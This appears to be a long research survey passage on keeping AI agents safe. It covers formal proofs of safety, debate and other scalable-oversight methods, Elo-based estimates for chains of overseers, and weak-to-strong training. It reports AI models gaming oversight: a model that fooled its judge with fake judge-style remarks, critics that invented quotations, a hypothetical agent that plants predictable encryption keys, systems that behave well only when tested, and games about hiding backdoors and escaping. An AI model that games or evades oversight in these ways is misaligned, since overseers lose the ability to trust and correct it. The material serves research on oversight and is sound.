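The bank's reviewers keep approving predictable keys because they judge each program by looking at it. They could instead require the agent to prove mathematically that no outsider can predict the keys, and have a computer check the proof. They would no longer need to understand the program, but would still need to know what the agent should prove.

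### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that come with such proofs. Each system would have a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is any mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, which is a broader use of the term than in robotics. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. Where designers cannot get a proof, they may settle for a bound on the probability of harm.

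The water tank's shield is a small example, with the range of flow rates as its world model and a specification that the tank must not overflow or run dry. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for far more general systems because they think testing cannot provide them. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only until it ended. They cite bridges as a precedent, since about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better engineering theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

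### Checking a proof without being able to find it

In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A *proof checker* is a program that tests each step in the same way, whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an excellent task for language models. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

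Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that a computer can check a proof too long for a person to read in practice. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked version in 11 days, largely autonomously. Reading its 13 million lines at one line a second, day and night, would take a person five months. But the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone who trusts the checker only needs to confirm that the formal version of the theorem means the same thing as that line.

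Human approval becomes less reliable as an agent's work gets harder to follow. A proof checker does not have this weakness because it does not need to follow the overall argument. A more skilled agent can prove more true statements, but it cannot get an invalid proof accepted unless the checker has a bug.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic and its partner Theorem have applied this approach to software libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

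The system described in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the *fuzz harnesses* that developers of these libraries already maintain. These are short test programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. The system compiles each harness and its library into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and adds checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes. It then combines the program with mathematical models of the processor and the Linux operating system, and generates the statement that Claude has to prove, so nobody writes a specification by hand.

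Claude's proofs are typically about 600,000 lines long. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version. Patching could have let Claude cheat by rewriting a program so that it trivially never crashed, so the training or scoring scheme penalised patches, and the developers logged and audited them.

The theorems cover 239 harnesses. Each theorem establishes that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without memory-safety violations or failed assertions (checks that the developers wrote into the code). This holds for every memory layout and operating-system response in the model, but only for single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. For some harnesses, the theorems also establish that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original.

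The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all, and testing a sample could only give an upper bound on the failure rate. The proof rules out any failure, provided its assumptions hold.

### What a correct proof can miss

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness uses a library in only one way, while other programs may use it differently. They illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The method can prove that the harness, which reads only once, never crashes. But the library limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. If a program with 64 bytes of data asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. An ordinary program can therefore trigger the bug even though the theorem about the harness is true. This example does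 not show how common such bugs are in the 123 real libraries.

Lim and colleagues' remedy is a *verification harness*, which covers every sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. AI agents work out these rules from the library's code and documentation. One such rule is that a program must open a stream before reading from it. Lim and colleagues checked the results by hand and published harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for others to prove. The proofs are harder because they must cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls. The rules must also be right, because rules that are too loose make a program's misuse of the library look like a bug in the library, while overly strict ones hide real bugs.

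The model of the environment can also be wrong. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library. Across 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs outside the part the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the verified program needs to run.

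Software is still a favourable case, because engineers design processors to follow a written description, and nobody has such a description of a city or a hospital patient. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than too few. For the water tank, the model would have to include the email that persuades the waterworks to raise the pressure. No proof can establish that the model includes everything relevant, because a proof only connects mathematical statements to one another, so people have to compare the model with the world.

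### Turning a requirement into mathematics

Suppose a company wants its agent to check a customer's identity before opening their records. A language model might translate this into a formula that requires both actions but allows them in either order. The formula would be syntactically valid, and a verifier would correctly certify that a plan satisfied it even if the agent opened the records first.

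Such errors have been common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, but a proof checker still cannot confirm that a formula matches what the company wanted, so someone has to compare the two.

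This comparison matters more when the same model does every part of the job. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write a formal version of some of Anthropic's software and got 16 sets of fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run does not show that the code is correct. If the model misinterprets the code, it can prove a theorem about a program that behaves differently from the real one. Tolmach and Klaus write for a verification company and have an interest in experts still being needed, but Lim and colleagues also conclude that the main difficulty has moved from finding proofs to deciding what to prove.

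Even a correct rule for each action may not make a whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that used tools to carry out transactions. A filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims they assessed, so the figures could change a lot with further research. They found no system that offers a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole task.

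### Could anyone write a specification for a general agent?

"Never crashes" is a useful specification for a software library, but a general agent can do harm without breaking any rule that simple. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that in open-ended settings it is hard to avoid a substantial gap between what people specify and what they intend, and they count this among the main reasons to worry about advanced AI. A rule against harming people would need formal definitions of harm and causation, which they acknowledge are not easy to write.

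However, designers may not need a complete account of what people value. They can define harm for a particular use, as in the rule that the shopping assistant must leave its user enough money for living costs. Researchers have also proposed general definitions of harm and causation. Designers who are unsure which definition to trust could use several specifications, or learn a range of them from data. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society should ideally decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

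These replies are most convincing for narrow uses. Using several specifications can protect people from a harm if at least one of them forbids it, but all of them are likely to omit a harm that nobody has thought of. Specifications learned from human judgements would probably omit it too.

People may also be able to write a rule without being able to certify every program that obeys it. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that must admit only programs that will never perform a forbidden operation. This requirement has a short, exact mathematical description, but the paper proves that no set of mechanically checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving unsafe ones.

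The proof uses programs that try to solve a puzzle and perform the forbidden operation only if they succeed. Such a program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. One example searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but mathematicians have not proved it, so nobody can certify that the program is safe. The program passed every test Pérez-Acle ran, up to a million steps. If programs have a time limit, a checker can in principle determine whether they are safe, but a checker that is always right must sometimes run for almost as long as the limit.

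A gatekeeper can still refuse any program that comes without a proof. It will then turn away some safe programs, but it will admit no unsafe ones if the specification and the model are right. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, rather than a way to classify every program. The hard cases were rare in simulations of 2.2 million random programs, but an agent trying to get past a gatekeeper that relied on limited testing would have reason to write one.

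*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters that inspect a model from outside face computational barriers.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to develop this approach. Its Technical Area 2 was meant to produce a general-purpose workflow for building AI systems with guarantees. ARIA stopped selecting a team for the second phase shortly before applications closed, and explained why in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. He also thought a dedicated team would be much less valuable than before, because he expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon.

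ARIA now lists Technical Area 2 of its *Safeguarded AI* programme as cancelled. The programme continues under Nora Ammann, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA has redirected it towards a broader set of mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity, where people can often state exactly what they want to prove. ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, so the cancellation is not evidence that general specifications are impossible.

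### A proof about the bank's keys

Proof could catch a harm that people fail to recognise, such as the flaw in the bank's encryption keys. Suppose the bank starts its key generator from a secret random number, called a seed. The bank's specification could require that no efficient program can predict the keys without the seed, whatever other information that program contains. The flawed generator would fail this requirement, because a program containing the agent's secret number could predict the keys. The agent could not supply a valid proof, so the bank would reject the generator without anyone finding the flaw. For a sound generator, the agent could offer a proof that assumes some mathematical problem is hard to solve, as cryptographers usually do.

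But suppose the generator contains two fixed constants, and the specification treats them as randomly chosen. The agent could prove that the keys are unpredictable even if it had chosen the constants so that it knew a secret number linking them. Every step of the proof would be valid, and the checker would accept it. To catch the flaw, a reviewer would have to ask where the constants came from.

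## Can AI assistance let people judge actions they do not understand?

The bank's reviewers may never think to ask where the key generator's two constants came from, but an AI critic might prompt them to. That question is much narrower than whether the whole program is safe. The reviewers could ask for the procedure that produced the constants, run it again and check whether it gives the same numbers.

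*Scalable oversight* covers methods, such as AI assistance, that are meant to let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger system. Researchers mostly want it for training AI models, but safety filters that learn from people's verdicts need reliable judgements too. If AI assistance let people recognise a harm they would otherwise miss, a filter could learn to block it.

### Three ways to help a judge

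In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Each model has a reason to find the flaws in its opponent's argument, so the judge does not have to. The method works only if the judge can recognise a flaw once it has been pointed out, and if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

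*Decomposition* splits a hard question into subquestions that people can answer, then combines the answers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows when small checks like these justify accepting a claim. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI model says to defend it. The paper proves that a reviewer can then keep the probability of accepting a false claim within a chosen limit by requiring enough passed checks, even if the model has unlimited computing power.

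The number of checks needed depends heavily on the task. A standard randomised test of a matrix multiplication catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so a wrong answer passes five tests with a probability of at most 1/2⁵, or about 3%. An error in a conference schedule can be much harder to find. If the schedule violates one of its 100 requirements, a reviewer who checks one requirement at random finds the problem 1% of the time, and has a 37% chance of missing it in 100 such checks. More checks also make the reviewer more likely to reject a sound claim. A reviewer who wrongly faults 2% of details would reject a sound claim about 10% of the time after five checks and 87% of the time after 100.

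Somebody would first have to find checks with a known chance of exposing the danger in an agent's action. Combining people's answers is not straightforward either. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

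In *nested oversight*, people oversee a model slightly stronger than the ones they already trust. Once they trust that model, it oversees a stronger one, and so on. Each overseer has to be good enough to judge the next model, and a dangerous model that passes undetected becomes the next overseer.

### What debate did for human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only dealt with exploratory research. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

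Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a change that would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = .028). Initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. The final figure represents 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. If these verdicts had been used as danger labels, about two in five would still have been wrong.

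In a comparison group, a single model argued for one answer, which was false half the time. Accuracy in that group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the gain from debate probably did not come just from reading about the topic.

Another group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the final figure was not significantly better than guessing after correction for the number of tests (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues take the nearly equal final accuracy of the two debate groups as a sign that the benefit transfers. However, the margin of error on the difference between the groups was about 14 percentage points either way. The experiment therefore does not settle whether following one debate would help a reviewer judge the next, similar action without a debate.

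Designers could use only the labels that people feel sure about. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold. Weighting votes by confidence also raised the accuracy of groups from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but this drop could be due to chance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

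Adding more judges of the same kind did not fix this. The researchers gave some members of seven-judge panels false beliefs and let the panels discuss each debate. When all seven judges were copies of one model, those in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models and personas, those in the minority abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

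### When a critic helps a weaker model

Five months earlier, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had reported large gains for some AI judges. In its version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

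The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well the judge identifies incorrect ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
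|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge often just summarised what it had read. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the critic's advantage, the judge's checking and general ability.

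Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, their approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the kind of mistake a safety filter most needs to avoid. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than from further rounds of argument.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A judge can test a proposed rule on a puzzle's example grids, or trace a program on the input that the critic says will break it. Rereading a debate can't verify a claim about 1970s aviation policy, so the judge must rely on memory and on which side sounds better. Elasky and colleagues also let the critic give its own opinion, whereas Carro and colleagues assigned the sides, so one of two equally fluent debaters always argued for something false. Finally, most of Carro's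 AI judges already knew the facts. Without induced beliefs, the commercial models were 84% to 93% correct before the debate, which left little for it to add. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits both sets of results.

An agent that is better than people at its work would probably have an advantage over its human judge as a critic. The harder condition to meet is that the judge can check the critic's claims. In the case of the bank's constants, the reviewers can do this by rerunning a short procedure. If the critic's objection took 40 pages of number theory, they would have to trust the critic or let another model decide.

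### Debaters that learn to win

The models in these experiments had not been trained to win debates. In practice, developers would train them to win, and the models might learn to exploit the judge instead of informing it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and used a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. This weaker judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers did, so they could tell when it was wrong.

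Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks into its solutions that looked as though the judge had written them. When training was 30% complete, nearly 90% of solutions contained such remarks. The model's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell.

The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the last two figures. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak, so developers without an answer key would not have needed to know when to stop training.

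The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. Even with the limit, the critic began raising petty objections and rarely conceded, although some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. A safety filter with such a critic could become very conservative, because the critic gets no reward for admitting that an action is safe.

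When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic even invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. In another test, they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whatever it was. A similar model could learn to classify the solutions accurately itself, but the critic was slow to learn how to convince the weaker judge.

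Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless length, professional-sounding jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. People were also right more often when the side telling the truth spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%).

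The researchers used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. If both sides used the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel. Only 30% of people could tell which side had used a trick. Those who could were less likely to agree with that side, so training judges to spot manipulation may be worth trying. People who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues did not test whether telling people to focus on such evidence would help.

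### Why deferring looks like good judgement

In most of these experiments, the judge had no reason to expect either side to be right, but a reviewer who works with a capable agent every day knows that the agent is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the reviewer's situation with 192 people, who answered questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could talk to an OpenAI model from 2023 and knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

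Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% with a model's help. But the model scored 75% on its own, so people would have done better to copy its answers. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, though it seemed to help when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants checked a model's answers through online research and became more confident in them, including the incorrect ones.

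An earlier experiment found that people and a model together could do better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that people had probably helped by answering the questions whose answers they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

A judge can score well by deferring to the model, yet provide no oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever the model says. Because today's models are mostly truthful, this judge would be more accurate than many careful ones.

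They propose measuring how much a method rewards honesty:

score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false).

Let p(true) be how strongly the judge believes an agent that argues for the true answer, and p(false) how strongly the judge believes one that argues for the false answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, and an agent that wants the judge's approval does better by telling the truth. For a judge who fully believes both agents, the difference is zero.

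In a small test with 100 school mathematics questions, debate gave honest agents the largest advantage. Their advantage was smaller when the judge could converse with a single adviser than when the judge had no adviser. Researchers running such a test must know the true answers and assume that a model told to lie behaves like one that has its own reasons to lie.

### How far a chain of overseers can reach

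Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treat it as a contest between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it, and they rate both with the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance. An opponent 400 points higher cuts it to about 9%.

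Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing more to learn. The slopes of these lines measure how much each role gains as models improve. In debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in code, the attackers improved much faster than the guards, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden function that worked.

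A chain can do better than a single contest because each guard faces a smaller gap in ability, but the guard has to win at every link. Suppose a game gives the guard a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. A guard facing an opponent with 400 more points of general ability then has a 50% chance of winning. If a model halfway between them serves as an extra link, the guard at each link has a 200-point advantage and a 76% chance of winning, which gives a 58% chance of winning at both. With three links the figure drops to 56%, because the better odds at each link don't make up for having to win at one more.

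Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to find the best number of links for each of their four games when the target system was 400 points above the first guard.

| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
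| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a narrated story | 9.4% |

Success fell further for stronger target systems. Debate is only a weak exception, because its estimated success rate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

These percentages are extrapolated from single contests, since the researchers never ran a whole chain. The calculation multiplies the links' chances of success as if they were independent, but models that share training data may share blind spots. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which is a rough proxy for ability. A single Elo number also cannot show that a model is good at catching one kind of deception and poor at another. And the models cheated because the researchers told them to. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any real system, though they do suggest that adding links will not make oversight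 work in games where the guard starts at a disadvantage.

### Subquestions on which experts disagree

Debate and decomposition are supposed to end in questions that a person can settle. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that they always will. They consider a plan to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next generation of agents is safe. One subquestion might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next agent. Experts could disagree about this even after reading everything relevant, but existing methods rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct answer.

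The same thing could happen with the bank's constants. Suppose the agent says they came from an old test file, since deleted. The critic calls this suspicious, and the agent replies that old files get deleted all the time. No further subquestion settles the matter, and cryptographers might disagree about whether to approve the program. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether that is usually true.

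Combining the parts is also difficult because they can share errors. Suppose five checks on an action would each miss a danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about 0.03% of the time. But if all five rely on one assumption that is false 10% of the time, and all fail when it is false, they all miss the danger at least 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method accounts for such shared errors satisfactorily. They also expect agents trained for human approval to make the kinds of mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

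In many settings, people can correct bad judgements later, as other fields have done when experiments failed. If a filter wrongly lets an agent delete a file, for example, developers can use the complaint to improve the filter. But where the first serious mistake could be catastrophic, there may be no chance to correct it.

### Physical and long-delayed harm

None of these experiments involved physical harm or harm that appeared long after the judgement. The judges dealt with short factual claims, programs, puzzles, detective stories and exam-style questions. Some of Recchia's questions concerned medicine, but nobody used the answers to treat patients. In Backdoor Code, the damage stays hidden until a particular input sets it off, but the researchers had that input and could trigger the damage at once. Wargames comes closest to delayed harm because its story covers five months, but a language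 model generated the events and determined at the end whether the AI system had escaped.

The researchers needed to know the correct answers to score the judges, and nobody yet knows them for a harm that takes ten years to appear. Past cases offer a partial solution. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight on research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, so that the researchers know the answer but the training data doesn't contain it. Somebody could do the same with products that regulators recently withdrew. Judges would see only what the manufacturers knew at launch, and AI models would debate whether to approve the products. The test would cover physical and delayed harm, but only harm that somebody eventually traced to its cause.

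## How do a supervisor's mistakes reach the agent?

Supervisors will sometimes approve a dangerous action, even with help from AI critics. An agent or filter trained on their verdicts learns only some of these mistakes. If the agent searches through many plans, it can become likely to find one that is wrongly approved, even when such mistakes are rare. An agent that never looks for mistakes will still get some dangerous actions past its filter over a long run.

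### Training a strong model on weak labels

Researchers study the effect of training by using a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had small language models label examples, then trained much larger "student" models on those labels. The students almost always became more accurate than their supervisors, even though they could have simply copied the supervisors' mistakes. This effect is now called *weak-to-strong generalization*.

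The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks between that model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

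Students did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Of the tasks tested, this one is the closest to learning from human feedback. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

### Which mistakes the student inherits

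Suppose the bank's reviewers wrongly approve 20% of the dangerous programs they see. If these approvals are random, 80% of the labels on any group of similar dangerous programs are right, and a student that learns the most common label will block the whole group. But suppose the wrong approvals are all for programs that generate predictable keys. A student that can distinguish these programs from the other dangerous ones will learn that reviewers always approve them, and will approve them too. A cruder student that cannot distinguish them will learn the most common label for dangerous programs as a whole, which is "dangerous", and will block them all, including the ones that generate predictable keys.

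Burns and colleagues compared random mistakes with mistakes that the student could reproduce exactly, using labels of equal accuracy. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but hardly improved on its supervisor when they were reproducible. When random mistakes were added to the reproducible ones, training removed only the random ones, so the student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before they were added.

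Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for students that fit a linear formula to a fixed description of each example. They split the supervisor's squared error into a part the student can represent and a part it cannot. In the simplest case,

student's error = A + representable part of the supervisor's error,

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error.

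In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A single supervisor would give the same figures if A were 2 and the supervisor's error had two parts, of size 1 and 4. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it inherited the small part and 2 + 4 = 6 if it inherited the large one.

The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best teacher. Li and Cai also prove that designers cannot always tell a good teacher from a bad one by the supervisors' answers alone. In another example, two supervisors give the same answers in two possible worlds, but training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. Without some correct labels, a designer can do no better than chance. The theorems cover only linear students, and all the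 experiments use synthetic data.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often, although larger models can represent more and so might be expected to inherit more mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the student's model could answer after training on correct labels. Students trained on the supervisor's labels still got about 72% of these right. Large models can probably answer many of the questions correctly before this training, and a small model's mistakes are probably hard for them to fit. This may not hold for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make human mistakes easier to copy.

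Collecting more labels from the same supervisor can also make things worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which a teacher learns from noisy data and then labels examples for a student of equal capacity. The student beats the teacher only if the number of examples falls within an intermediate range. With too few, it learns little, and with too many, it reproduces the teacher's errors. Those errors came from random noise, but the trained teacher repeats them every time, so more labels do not average them out. When the student has greater capacity than the teacher, more labels help in some conditions and hurt in others.

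### AI researchers and a production model

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an attempt to use AI to find better ways of learning from a weak supervisor. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chatbot answers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

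The best method also worked on new kinds of data, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The student and supervisor were both small open models, with about 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The model improved by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the most effective one, but the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says it had recovered 78% of the gap in the lab. The trial therefore did not test the method that had recovered 97%.

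The method estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong, partly by checking it against the strong model's preference between the two answers. The researchers measured Sonnet 4's preferences by having it choose "A" or "B" without reasoning first, and these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking would have helped, but they did not try one. A single attempt is weak evidence about whether such methods can work on large models, but it shows that a high score in the lab may not carry over.

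### Learning which labels to trust

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, try to remove a weak teacher's mistakes before the student learns from them. They train a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's answers is correct from the teacher's activations (the numbers it computes while producing the answer). The student learns only from the answers that this network rates most trustworthy.

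In one test on general-knowledge questions, the teacher was right 43.1% of the time, and the student was right 73.8% of the time before training. Training on randomly chosen teacher answers raised the student's accuracy only to 74.7%. Training on trusted answers raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct answers. Across eight teacher-student pairs, training on trusted answers was significantly better than training on correct ones in one case, significantly worse in two, and not significantly different in five.

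The trust network itself has to learn from correct labels. These can come from a different dataset, but the network became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. If the supervisor is human, designers would also need a substitute for the activations.

Selecting labels does not fill gaps in the supervisor's knowledge either. If the network rejected every label on the bank's key generators, the student would get no training on them.

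### When the agent's actions become the training data

In these experiments, researchers chose the examples that the supervisor labelled. In reinforcement learning, the supervisor labels the agent's own actions, so the agent can learn to take actions that the supervisor misjudges.

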